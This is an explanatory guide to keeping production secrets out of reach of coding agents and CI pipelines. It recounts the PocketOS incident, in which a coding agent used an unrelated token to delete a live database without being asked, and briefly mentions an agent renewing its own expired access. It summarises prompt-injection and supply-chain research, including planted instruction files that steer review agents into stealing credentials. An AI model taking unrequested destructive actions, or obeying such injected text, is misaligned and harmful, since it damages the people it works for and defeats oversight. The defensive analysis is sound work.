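The same key can be stored in several places on one machine. In an attack known as Shai-Hulud 2, malicious packages searched the computers that installed them for secrets. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys, analysed what the packages collected in its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). It found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, editor settings and build output, so a developer who deletes her .env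 file may leave seven copies behind. However, 59% of these machines were pipeline runners, so the figures don't describe laptops alone.

Connector configuration files can also contain credentials. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when it tested them. Some official setup guides tell users to put the key directly in the file.

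### How PocketOS lost its database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The next day, while the data was still missing, PocketOS founder Jer Crane gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

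To do this, the agent needed a token for Railway, the company that hosted the database. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the live volume without asking for confirmation. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

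Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, according to Crane, so they disappeared too. The newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could get the data back.

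Writing for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed most of this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to everything in the account, the widest access Railway offers. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. He disagreed about the backups, saying that the request made them look unavailable on the customer's screen and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The published accounts don't make clear which copy Railway used.

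The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the entry in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* give the same date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, puts it a day later, apparently by mistake.

They also differ on how much PocketOS lost. Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced on the Sunday. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The report that three months' bookings were lost comes from Crane's first post, and some summaries are still out of date. The OECD's AI-written *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*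 still lists "significant data loss". No outsider seems to have checked the restored database, but Crane had already contacted lawyers and would have had good reason to complain if anything was missing.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days, while Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, say it took 30 minutes. Both can be true, because Cooper counted from when he connected with Crane. Crane had posted a public message to him within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the two days passed before the restoration started.

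Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science cautions that such a statement reads like a confession but may only be text that fits the conversation. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The deletion succeeded because of the token's permissions and the request the agent sent.

### Which control would have stopped it

Several controls could have made the incident much smaller, and each would have worked at a different moment.

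| Control | What would have happened on 24 April | Who could have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| A token that can only change domains | Railway refuses the deletion | Railway, by offering such a token |
| Keeping the token where the agent can't reach it | The agent has no token to send | PocketOS |
| Delayed deletion on every interface | PocketOS cancels the deletion within 48 hours | Railway |
| Backups stored separately | PocketOS restores the latest backup | PocketOS or Railway |

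In principle, a domain-only token is the best of these, because it can't harm the database no matter where someone leaves it. It is less clear whether PocketOS could have had one. Crane complained that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a single environment of a single project, but that the steps for creating a token made it easy to pick the widest. He is right that a narrower token was available, but if Crane needed it for the live site's domains, it would have had to cover the production environment, which also contains the live volume. Crane's complaint that tokens can't be limited by operation therefore still stands, at least for the ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab describes.

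Token storage is the remaining control that PocketOS could have applied by itself and that would have prevented the deletion. A reply in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, makes much the same point more harshly. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. This is a fair criticism of Railway, but other companies can learn from it to treat every token as able to do anything in the account until they have checked.

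Delayed deletion would have made the agent's request harmless without blocking it. It also protects every customer, including those who are careless with tokens, and Railway now applies it to the interface the agent used. But it covers only deletion, so it would not stop an agent from setting every rental price to zero or sending the customer list to a stranger.

PocketOS eventually recovered its data from separate backups, if Railway used its disaster copies. Separate backups are the control to have when everything else fails, but customers lose any changes made since the last backup and have to wait for the restore.

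### Keys the agent can use but never see

Some tools keep the key away from the model. The agent sends a request without it, and a program outside the sandbox, often called a broker, adds the key as the request leaves. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues for this kind of separation, with the keys in a vault.

A broker prevents token leaks, including theft by a malicious package in the project, but it doesn't change what the token can do. If PocketOS had kept its token in a broker that served the agent, the agent could have sent the same deletion request, the broker would have added the token, and Railway would have deleted the same volume.

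A broker can prevent misuse if it also refuses some requests. At the bookshop, it might add the payment provider's key to requests that look up a payment but not to requests that issue a refund. This is easy when each operation has its own web address. But Railway's interface uses GraphQL, a standard that lets very different operations share an address and names the operation inside the message. A broker that checked only the address would have treated a domain change and a volume deletion alike.

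### When a staging credential is a production secret

People often recommend giving agents credentials for test or staging systems, "where any damage can be well contained", as a practitioner quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) puts it. This is good advice if damage there can't reach production, but PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it deleted the live database.

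UIS DevOps treats a credential for a copy of sensitive live data as a production secret, and it counts stored password hashes as sensitive. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that a thief can test guesses against. The bookshop's staging database might therefore help someone get into real customers' accounts, even though customers can't buy books through it.

The team applies the same rule to outside services that staging shares with production. Identity providers, the services that check who is signing in, are probably the most serious case. If the bookshop uses one account at its identity provider for both sites, an agent with the staging administrator's key might create a user that the live site also accepts.

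Following this rule takes time and money, because somebody has to invent realistic data and pay for separate accounts. Some faults also appear only with real customers' records. A small company may decide that a few fake orders are enough for its agent and that an engineer will investigate those faults herself.

### Giving the agent its own, smaller authority

The most direct way to keep an agent from inheriting a developer's access is to give it its own identity. At the bookshop, the agent could have separate accounts on the laptop and at the cloud provider, with permission to read the code and change the test project. The developer could then revoke the agent's access without locking herself out. But a separate cloud account helps little if the agent still runs under her laptop login, because it can use her cached cloud session instead.

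Separate configuration directories have the same weakness. Tools such as gcloud and kubectl read logins from a particular folder or file, and an environment variable can point them to a different one. A developer can start her agent with an empty one, so that the tools find no production login. UIS DevOps offers this as an alternative to revoking the login. But the original folder is still on the disk, and an agent under the same user account can read it or point the tools back to it. The method prevents accidents, but a developer also needs a sandbox that hides the original folder to meet the team's rule that no production secret may be in a file the agent can read.

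Ganesan proposes a more ambitious design that he has not fully built. Each agent gets a different key for each service, held in the computer's secure hardware, where neither the model nor the programs it starts can copy it. A person signs a statement of what the agent may do, on which services and until when. A separate program, the authenticator, checks each request against this statement before signing the request. For riskier actions, it also sends a description of the exact action to the person's phone for approval, which can't be reused for another action.

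Under this design, PocketOS could have signed a statement that allowed domain changes, and the authenticator would not have signed the deletion. The agent also couldn't have used a forgotten token, provided nobody had left one on the disk. That is hard to ensure, because old keys keep working until someone revokes them. Ganesan admits that the authenticator may have trouble identifying which program on a laptop is requesting a signature, and the design assumes that nobody hostile has administrator rights. Services that can't check the new signatures would still need ordinary tokens.

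Railway already offers a simpler version of some of this. Its connector for agents lets the user choose which projects the agent can access, issues short-lived tokens and doesn't store them on disk. Abdelwahab says its fixed set of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is an overstatement, since an agent can misuse any tool on the list, but a short list of tools is far safer than a token for the whole account.

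### A token for a year and a token for a job

Suppose the bookshop's developer has a token that lasts a year and works in development, staging and production. The developer could instead use a token issued for a single job that updates staging and takes at most 15 minutes.

| | Year-long token | Token for one job |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in minutes | 525,600 | 15 |
| Environments | 3 | 1 |
| Minutes multiplied by environments | 1,576,800 | 15 |
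| Average time left if stolen at a random moment | About six months | 7.5 minutes |

By this measure the year-long token is about 105,000 times as exposed as the short one. That figure overstates the difference, because the shop needs a new short token for every job. With 20 jobs a day, one after another, a short token is valid for up to 300 minutes each day, or 109,500 minutes a year, which lowers the ratio to about 14.

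The relevant ratio depends on the threat. If someone finds an old log or a discarded laptop, every job token in it has expired but the year-long token may still work, so the short-lived token is far safer. If malware stays on the machine, it can steal each new job token as it arrives, and the short-lived token's advantage is closer to a factor of 14.

A short token lifetime offers almost no protection against an agent's own mistakes during the job. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and a 15-minute token lasts a hundred times as long. The bookshop's live orders would survive such a mistake only because the job token doesn't work in production.

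How well a short-lived token limits access also depends on how the agent gets the next one. If a login cached on the laptop can request new production tokens at any time, the agent can renew its access every 15 minutes, and the login is itself a production secret. Microsoft's agent did roughly this when its token expired and it found the sign-in procedure.

### Replacing a key after exposure

UIS DevOps staff must rotate (replace) any exposed secret at once. This rule makes sense even when the agent probably never opened the file, because the developer often can't be certain of that, and an agent that did open the file has sent the key to the model's provider.

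Deleting the file is not enough, since the key still works for anyone who has a copy. The bookshop needs to create a new key, install it wherever the live site uses the old one, revoke the old key and confirm that it no longer works. GitGuardian says replacing a key is rarely simple, because teams copy keys into build systems, container images and other teams' settings. Many teams do nothing for fear of breaking something. More than 64% of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

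Companies also need to be able to rotate keys quickly for reasons unrelated to agents. In October 2026 attackers broke into Railway itself. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the attackers decrypted some of the variables customers had stored there, in at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Customers who had kept all their keys away from agents could still have been affected.

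### Leaked keys in AI-assisted code

Agents also put keys into code. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits that named Claude Code as co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

The monthly figures are more encouraging. Claude Code's rate peaked in August 2025 at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, then fell to 13 by December, about level with humans. GitGuardian notes that the fall coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but it can't separate the model's effect from changes in how people worked.

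The yearly average of 3.2% can't be higher than the worst month's 3.1%, so GitGuardian must have counted the two differently or made a mistake. The general pattern, an early gap that later closed, is more reliable than either figure.

Part of the gap may have come from commit size. From April, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones, so double the leak rate per commit could mean a similar rate per line. The count also covers only commits that disclose the agent's help. GitGuardian sells secret detection, and *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes the company's earlier totals as a vendor's measurement and not a census, because they depend on what its detectors recognise. The commits all date from 2025, and current models may behave differently.

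Private repositories matter more than public ones for what an agent can reach, because an agent at work reads them and they contain secrets more often. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones, probably because people are less careful with code they don't expect strangers to see. At the bookshop, an agent might find the live database's password in a script that an engineer wrote three years ago, without having to search her laptop.

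### Inventories, decoys and logs

An organisation can't keep keys away from agents if it doesn't know which keys exist. GitGuardian recommends an inventory of every account and key that software uses, recording who owns each one and what it can access. The access entry should be based on the provider's list of permissions or, failing that, a harmless test in an empty project, rather than the key's intended purpose. PocketOS, for example, would probably have written "custom domains" next to its token, because that was what the token was for.

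Scanning tools can fill in much of the inventory, but they look mainly for keys written in code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that skills, add-ons that teach an agent a task, can contain keys in ordinary prose or print them into the text the model reads, where existing detectors don't look. GitGuardian also found that 28% of incidents began outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, often because somebody pasted a key while fixing an urgent fault.

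A decoy credential looks like a real key but opens nothing, and it alerts the team to any attempt to use it. The bookshop could put one in an old settings file, labelled as the live deployment key. No script or person needs it, so an alert means that an intruder or an agent has found the key and tried it. If the shop's own agent tried it, the team has learned that the agent will use keys it wasn't given.

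A decoy key triggers an alert only when it is used, not when it is read, and an agent that finds a real key first may never touch the decoy. In a case like PocketOS, the alert might have come a few seconds before the deletion or not at all. Decoys work best on a machine that the team believes is already free of real keys, where an alert leaves time to investigate.

Logs help only if they show who acted. Railway's interface handled the agent's request as it would have handled a pipeline's, because the token was the same. If the agent has its own account, the team can identify its actions in the log and look for odd combinations, such as an attempt to delete storage from an account meant for domain changes. This doesn't work if the agent uses the developer's login. UIS DevOps has its agents add an "Assisted-by" line to the code changes they help write. The line is useful for reviewers, but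 the agent adds it itself, and it doesn't cover what the agent does to a server.

Ganesan's authenticator would keep its own record of every request it signs or refuses, listing the agent, the person who authorised it, the action and the result. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so deleting an entry leaves a visible break. An administrator could still switch the authenticator off, but that would leave a visible gap in the record. Actions that need no credential, such as editing a file, never reach the authenticator, so the record depends on the harness to report them, and Ganesan labels those entries as reported by the harness.

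## Shared build systems, extensions and connectors

An agent that holds no production credentials can still change production if it can write to something that a production job later uses. Suppose the imaginary bookshop has removed every production credential from its developer's laptop. Her agent can still publish to the shop's private package registry, the store from which its builds install shared code. If the release build always installs the newest version of each package, the next release will include whatever the agent published, even though no colleague has seen it in a pull request.

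Other shared parts create similar routes. Test and release jobs may run on the same machine or load the same saved files, and a developer's editor runs extensions that somebody else can update. To include these routes when listing what an agent can reach, a team has to record what the agent can write as well as what it can read, then identify which other programs will run what it writes.

### Outside text in a pipeline agent

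Some agents run inside the pipeline. Many projects use an AI tool to review pull requests or sort issues, the reports and requests that people file on GitHub. Any GitHub user can file an issue on a public project. The bookshop's repository is private, but if its contact form turns each complaint into an issue, strangers can add text there too.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes two patterns in which such text can take control of a pipeline through prompt injection. In "prompt-to-agent", a stranger's text becomes part of an agent's prompt, and the agent may follow it using the job's tools and permissions. In "prompt-to-script", an ordinary script acts on a model's answer, so the model itself may not need any tools.

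A workflow in OpenAI's public repository for Codex put the title and text of each new issue into a prompt that asked Codex to choose labels, and its settings let any GitHub user trigger this. A second job then applied whatever labels Codex had chosen. A wrong label does little harm, but the same arrangement could do a lot of damage in a job that edits files or publishes releases. OpenAI acknowledged a report about the workflow.

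The researchers began with 1,033 reusable actions (ready-made pipeline steps) from GitHub's AI-assisted category and from keyword searches. Of these, 160 ran an agent with tools, 572 only returned a model's text, and 301 used no language model. While 453 accepted a prompt and 371 passed a model's output to later steps, only 21 let a project restrict who could trigger them. A language model extracted these properties, and its answers matched the researchers' own on 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100 actions.

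They then built TaintAWI, a program that looks for both patterns without running the workflow. It marks as tainted any text an outsider can write and follows that text from step to step. If tainted text enters a prompt, TaintAWI treats the model's answer as tainted too, even if the answer repeats none of it. The program reports a fault when tainted text reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, or when a tainted answer reaches a command that changes something. It then drops cases in which an outsider could not start the job. An instruction telling the model to ignore injections doesn't count as protection, since the model reads it alongside the attack.

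TaintAWI flagged 519 faults in 13,392 workflows. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and judged 496 exploitable, a precision of 95.6%. Of those, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers formally reported 85 and received 26 replies, and in 24 of those cases the fault was accepted or fixed. Some of the 496 may be hard to exploit in practice, for example because a secret is missing or the workflow no longer runs.

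The number of faults TaintAWI missed is harder to estimate. Four other scanners raised about 5,760 alerts that TaintAWI did not. The researchers checked 400 of these and found 13 real faults. At that rate, TaintAWI would have missed roughly 190 faults, or fewer if the scanners flagged some of the same workflows. It may have found only about three-quarters of the faults that at least one of the five scanners could detect.

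Most of the confirmed faults did not involve an agent with a terminal. Prompt-to-script accounted for 419 cases and prompt-to-agent for 103, with 26 in both groups. The ai-inference action, which only returns text, appeared in 393 cases, about half of the 795 workflows that used it. Anthropic's Claude Code action appeared in 13 cases out of 5,212 workflows.

The difference probably comes from the defaults. Anthropic's action normally refuses to run for people without write access, while ai-inference has no such check. Copying may also have contributed, since seven of the workflows whose maintainers replied use ai-inference in a file called summary.yml, which suggests a common template. A safe default in the action protects far more projects than advice to each project's maintainers, since only 56 of 881 workflows with a tainted path had an effective check of their own.

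Prompt-to-script faults are fairly simple to fix when the answer can be short. The bookshop's script could accept only "delivery", "payment" or "website" and discard anything else, so a malicious complaint would at worst get the wrong label. A summary can't come from a fixed list, so the script has to treat it only as text, never as part of a command.

Wang and colleagues also recommend giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's text out of the maintainer's instructions, but the agent still reads it, so the job's permissions also need to be narrow.

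### What GitInject found on real runners

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attacks on five GitHub workflows, using tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. The testing program creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, submits an issue or pull request containing an attack, checks what happened and deletes the repository. Fifteen of the 23 combinations tested succeeded with at least one model.

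They used real runners because whether an attack succeeds often depends on what is on the machine. GitHub's standard step for fetching code, for example, leaves a repository token on the runner's disk unless the workflow turns this off. A simulated runner has no such token, so an attempt to steal it fails in simulation.

The researchers compared three simulators with real runs in 69 cases, 14 of which succeeded on the real runner. AgentDojo, the best of the three, correctly predicted four of the 14 successes and wrongly predicted success in eight of the other 55 cases. The other two predicted failure every time, yet agreed with the real runs in 80% of cases, compared with 74% for AgentDojo. None of the three was designed for pipelines.

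The researchers also ruled out a suspected fault by testing it in real runs. An attack hidden in a test's error log worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but when they repeated it from an outsider's copy of the repository, GitHub never started the vulnerable job.

The most serious fault involved instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which coding agents read as instructions from the project's owner. When an agent reviews a pull request, the runner fetches the proposed version of the project, including any instruction file the contributor has added, so a stranger can write the reviewing agent's instructions.

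Seven of the nine models obeyed such a file in both attacks tested, one that stole a credential and another that made the reviewer overlook a security flaw. The same instructions failed in ten of 14 paired comparisons when they appeared in the pull request's description instead.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks, and newer models may too. But the researchers ran each test only five times, and an attack that fails five times out of five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model tested, obeyed the file in both attacks, so a team can't assume that a newer model will solve the problem.

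The theft of the Gemini key depended on a change the researchers made to the workflow's trigger, which allowed jobs started by outside pull requests to receive secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning. The change makes Google's results look worse than they would have under its default settings.

The researchers then tested defences against nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary reviews.

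| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't leave the repository token on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted contributors | 0 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown defences together | 2 | 4 |
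| The same three, for trusted contributors only | 0 | 3 |

Every project should keep the token off the disk, because doing so takes one line and has no downside. The filter for trusted contributors did best partly because all nine attacks came from strangers. It wouldn't help against a malicious instruction file that someone had already merged. Advisory-only permissions prevented automatic merging, but the attacks still produced misleading reviews or exposed credentials.

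Removing Markdown files also removes genuine documentation, and agents increasingly load instructions from other kinds of file. The researchers' broader fix is to keep all agent configuration from unmerged branches away from the agent, but the team then has to update its list of configuration files whenever the tool changes.

Isbarov and colleagues left human approval out of the comparison because it makes review no longer fully automatic. A maintainer can prevent all of the attacks by refusing to start the job, but if she approves it without noticing a new instruction file, the agent is as exposed as before.

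### A cache shared with the release job

A build cache saves time by letting jobs reuse files that earlier jobs downloaded or built. But a job that can write to the cache can affect every job that loads from it.

In December 2025 Cline added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and Claude could run terminal commands. *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of what followed (Rizwan, 2026), calls this setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

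The issue-sorting job could read the code and write to issues but could not change the repository. However, it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held the keys for publishing Cline's software. Someone who took control of the sorting job could replace files that the release job would later load.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the fault on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February, then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. While replacing its keys, the company deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The token it should have deleted still worked, and on 17 February someone used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool.

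The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for, and stayed available for about eight hours. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the cache to get the token but gives no direct evidence that this attacker did.

GitHub has since closed much of this route. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job that outsiders can start may no longer write to the main branch's shared cache. But this restriction depends on what starts the job, not what it reads, so if the bookshop's agent sorts complaints on a nightly schedule, its job can still write to the cache while reading strangers' text. Google's example workflow for scheduled issue sorting let strangers' text reach the agent until Wang and colleagues reported it.

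According to GitHub, teams can now set cache access for each workflow or job. They should deny it to a scheduled job like this one. Cline went further and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing keys. This probably makes its release builds slower, but release jobs run rarely enough that most teams could accept the delay.

### How someone altered the Amazon Q extension

In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, and AWS distributed it to users in version 1.84.0 of the VS Code extension. The attacker used a GitHub token from the extension's build configuration, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The token's permissions were too broad, which let the attacker add code to the extension's public repository. The release process then included that code automatically.

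AWS found that a syntax error had kept the code from running, so customers' systems were unchanged. The company replaced the credentials, withdrew the version and released a clean one. The code had passed all of AWS's pre-release controls, so only the attacker's mistake kept it from running.

A separate bulletin, AWS (2025), explains how the attacker got the token. AWS's build service, CodeBuild, could automatically build code from a stranger's pull request. That code ran in the same environment as the repository token and could read the token from memory. AWS added protection against this but warned that code in a build can still use anything the build environment has access to. It strongly recommends against automatically building pull requests from untrusted contributors.

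Amazon Q's developers could have prevented the release in several ways. If they had not built strangers' code automatically, the attacker's code would never have run where it could reach the token. A read-only token would not have let the attacker change the repository. Someone comparing the release with the approved changes might also have noticed the addition. A different AI model would not have helped, because the attack went through the build system.

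Filters that restrict builds to trusted people can also fail. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) describes four AWS repositories whose filters were supposed to accept only certain account numbers. The filters could match part of a number, so a longer number that contained a trusted one also passed. Researchers from the security company Wiz used the fault to gain write access to one repository and reported it. AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours and found no sign that anyone else had used the fault.

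### When an update brings the attacker in

A careful developer can still install a tampered tool. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace offered a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports at most 5,000 Cursor users were affected. Cursor said it had no evidence of a problem with the official distribution and that Anthropic had not developed the malicious version.

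Hall (2026) points out in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that an extension runs with the permissions of the editor and its user. Phorion, the security company Hall runs, found a malicious version of the official Claude Code extension. Its code started as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It tried to give the attacker a lasting way to log in to the computer, and reported the names, but not the values, of environment variables that looked like credentials.

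If the bookshop's developer had installed it, the attacker would have found no production keys on her laptop. But with a working login, he could have waited until she signed in to the live system for an emergency repair, or added a few lines of code to her next change. Keeping keys off a machine limits what an attacker can take immediately, but it is less effective against an attacker who keeps access.

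A longer chain of attacks of this kind reached GitHub in May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026). Attackers altered packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, and used them to steal the GitHub login of a developer who worked on Nx Console, a popular editor extension. With that login, they published a malicious version of Nx Console. A GitHub employee installed it, which let the attackers copy about 3,800 of GitHub's private repositories. A coding agent's extension has the same access as Nx Console, although Nx Console isn't an AI tool.

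Waiting before installing an update would have avoided several of these problems. The tampered Claude Code extension was available for 11 hours and the altered Cline package for eight, so a three-day wait would have avoided both. GitHub now applies a three-day wait by default in Dependabot, its tool for updating libraries, with an exception for security fixes. This method depends on someone else finding the fault during those three days.

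Pinning, which means specifying an exact version, prevents unexpected updates only if that version can't change. The technical blogger Robert notes that a label on a GitHub action, whether "v4" or the more precise "v4.1.1", can later point to different code. It is much harder to do this with a commit hash, a long identifier computed from the code and its history. But a pinned action may still download other code that nobody has pinned. GitHub plans to let workflows lock these indirect dependencies too.

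### Connectors and credential stores

Starting a connector runs its code, so a connector can be a route to production even before the agent uses it. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a fault in the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins. If a developer opened a malicious project and told the editor to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository could steal your AWS* reports that Amazon now requires the user's approval before any connector starts and limits which environment variables connectors can access.

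The second half of that fix matters even when a connector isn't malicious. The bookshop's calendar connector needs only one login, but if it inherits every environment variable from the developer's terminal, it also gets her cloud keys.

A connector's permissions in the system it connects to are easier to misjudge. Suppose the bookshop keeps its passwords in a credential store and gives the agent a "read-only" connector to check which settings the site needs. For most data, read-only access is safer than write access, because someone who can only read the orders table can't change an order. But anyone who reads the live database's password can log in and change the orders.

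An agent that can read a password store effectively has everything in it, even if it hasn't read a password yet. If the connector is later removed, the team also has to replace every password the agent could have read.

The malicious version of Nx Console collected login tokens for HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used credential store, and the contents of victims' 1Password vaults. A thief with a Vault token can read everything the token's owner could read there, even secrets that were never on that person's computer.

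Some secret stores have separate permissions for listing the names of secrets and reading their values. An agent that can see that "live database password" exists, but can't read it, can still write the site's configuration. The team also has to check that the agent can't change the store's access rules, since it could then give itself permission to read the values.

A connector to another service may also expose credentials to the tool. If the bookshop's cloud control panel displays the live site's environment variables, a "view only" connector to that panel can read the passwords in them. A connector to a chat channel can likewise read a key that an engineer once pasted there.

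### Which remedy fits which fault

Closing one of these routes has no effect on the others. For example, a team with a completely separate release machine may still load a poisoned cache onto it.

| Fault | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test code and release code run on the same machine | A separate runner for releases, newly created for each job | The release job fetches harmful files from elsewhere |
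| A stranger can start a job that holds secrets | No secrets or write access for such jobs | The agent gives a misleading answer |
| A script acts on whatever a model returns | A fixed format and a list of allowed values, which the script checks | The model picks the wrong allowed value |
| A less trusted job can write to the release job's cache | A separate cache for releases, or none | The release code itself is harmful |
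| A tool or package updates without review | An exact version and a waiting period | The chosen version was already harmful |
| An agent can publish a package that the release installs | Publishing only from the pipeline, after approval | The approver misses the fault |
| A connector can read a credential store | Access to names only, or a store with no live credentials | Another service displays the same values |

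For most teams, the second row is the place to start, because the Amazon Q attack began there and a team can now fix that weakness in all its repositories at once. GitHub (2026) described rules that let an organisation ban the trigger that gives outside pull requests access to secrets and allow only the ordinary pull request trigger. The rules became generally available later that year.

npm has also made stolen publishing tokens less useful. Since May 2026 a project can choose "staged publishing", in which a new version waits until a person approves it with a second login factor. A stolen pipeline token could then upload an altered package like Cline's but could not release it. Cline's own remedy was to stop using long-lived npm tokens, so that only a specific GitHub workflow can publish. That protects against a stolen token but not against someone who controls the workflow.

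### Scanning workflows for these faults

Because workflows are text files, a program can check them without running them. On one server, TaintAWI analysed all 13,392 workflows in about 12 minutes. At that speed, a team could scan every pull request that changes a workflow, including those an agent opens.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the best of the other scanners raised 2,079 alerts but covered only 78 of the 496 confirmed faults. But the comparison favours TaintAWI, because the list of confirmed faults came from TaintAWI's own reports. The other scanners also had no rules for following a model's answer into a later script.

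Each of the four scanners found between 66 and 78 of the 103 prompt-to-agent faults. One of them, CodeQL, the engine behind GitHub's code scanning, found 76 after the researchers specified which inputs were prompts. A team that already uses CodeQL could therefore catch many of these faults by adding that information, although it would have to sort through a large number of false alarms.

No scanner of this kind can detect everything the jobs share. A workflow file may name a runner without showing that the deployment job used the same machine an hour earlier. It also doesn't show how broad a token's permissions are, as in the Amazon Q case, or who can publish to the package registry. Somebody has to look these up in the settings of other systems.

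Live tests cover some of this gap. GitInject is open source, so a team can adapt it to test a copy of its own workflow in a temporary repository with fake secrets. At the bookshop, somebody could check whether a harmless instruction file in an unmerged branch changes the agent's review, and whether the test job can write a file that the release job then loads. GitHub is also previewing a feature that records all outgoing connections from workflow jobs. If a release job that normally contacts four addresses contacts a fifth, that is worth investigating even if every scan has passed.

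## Automated merges and the limits of code review

Suppose the imaginary bookshop has closed every route described so far. Its agent has no production credential, and the release job loads nothing the agent could have tampered with. The pipeline still deploys whatever reaches the main branch. If nobody has to approve the deployment, permission to merge a change is also permission to put it on the live site.

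Many teams deploy every merge on purpose, because small releases are easier to understand and undo than large ones. A token that can merge is then a production secret under UIS DevOps's definition, even if it can't log in to any server. These teams can require human approval after the merge by naming reviewers for the production environment. Otherwise the only review is the one before the merge, which can be bypassed in several ways.

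### How a merge loses its human decision

Auto-merge merges a pull request once all required reviews and tests have passed, according to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*. If the bookshop requires a colleague's approval, auto-merge only saves someone from having to click the merge button. If the shop requires only tests, an agent with the developer's token could turn on auto-merge for its own pull request and get it merged without any human involvement. The "Require pull request reviews before merging" setting, with at least one approval required, prevents this.

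Auto-merge can also put a change live within minutes of a reviewer's approval, even if the reviewer added "check the column name first." GitHub can block the merge until someone marks every comment as resolved, but it's safer to withhold approval until someone has checked the name. GitHub turns auto-merge off if someone without write access pushes to the pull request, according to its *Managing auto-merge for pull requests in your repository*. But an agent that uses the developer's token has write access, so its pushes leave auto-merge on. The team therefore needs the setting that cancels earlier approvals when someone pushes new commits.

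Dependency bots such as Dependabot open many pull requests to update libraries. Most are routine, so some teams merge them automatically when the tests pass. Each merge then puts a stranger's new code on the live site without a person approving it. To require approval, the team can name a code owner, a person or group responsible for particular files, for the files that list the shop's libraries, and turn on "Require review from code owners". GitHub then blocks any change to those files until an owner approves it. The rule also delays urgent security fixes until an owner is available.

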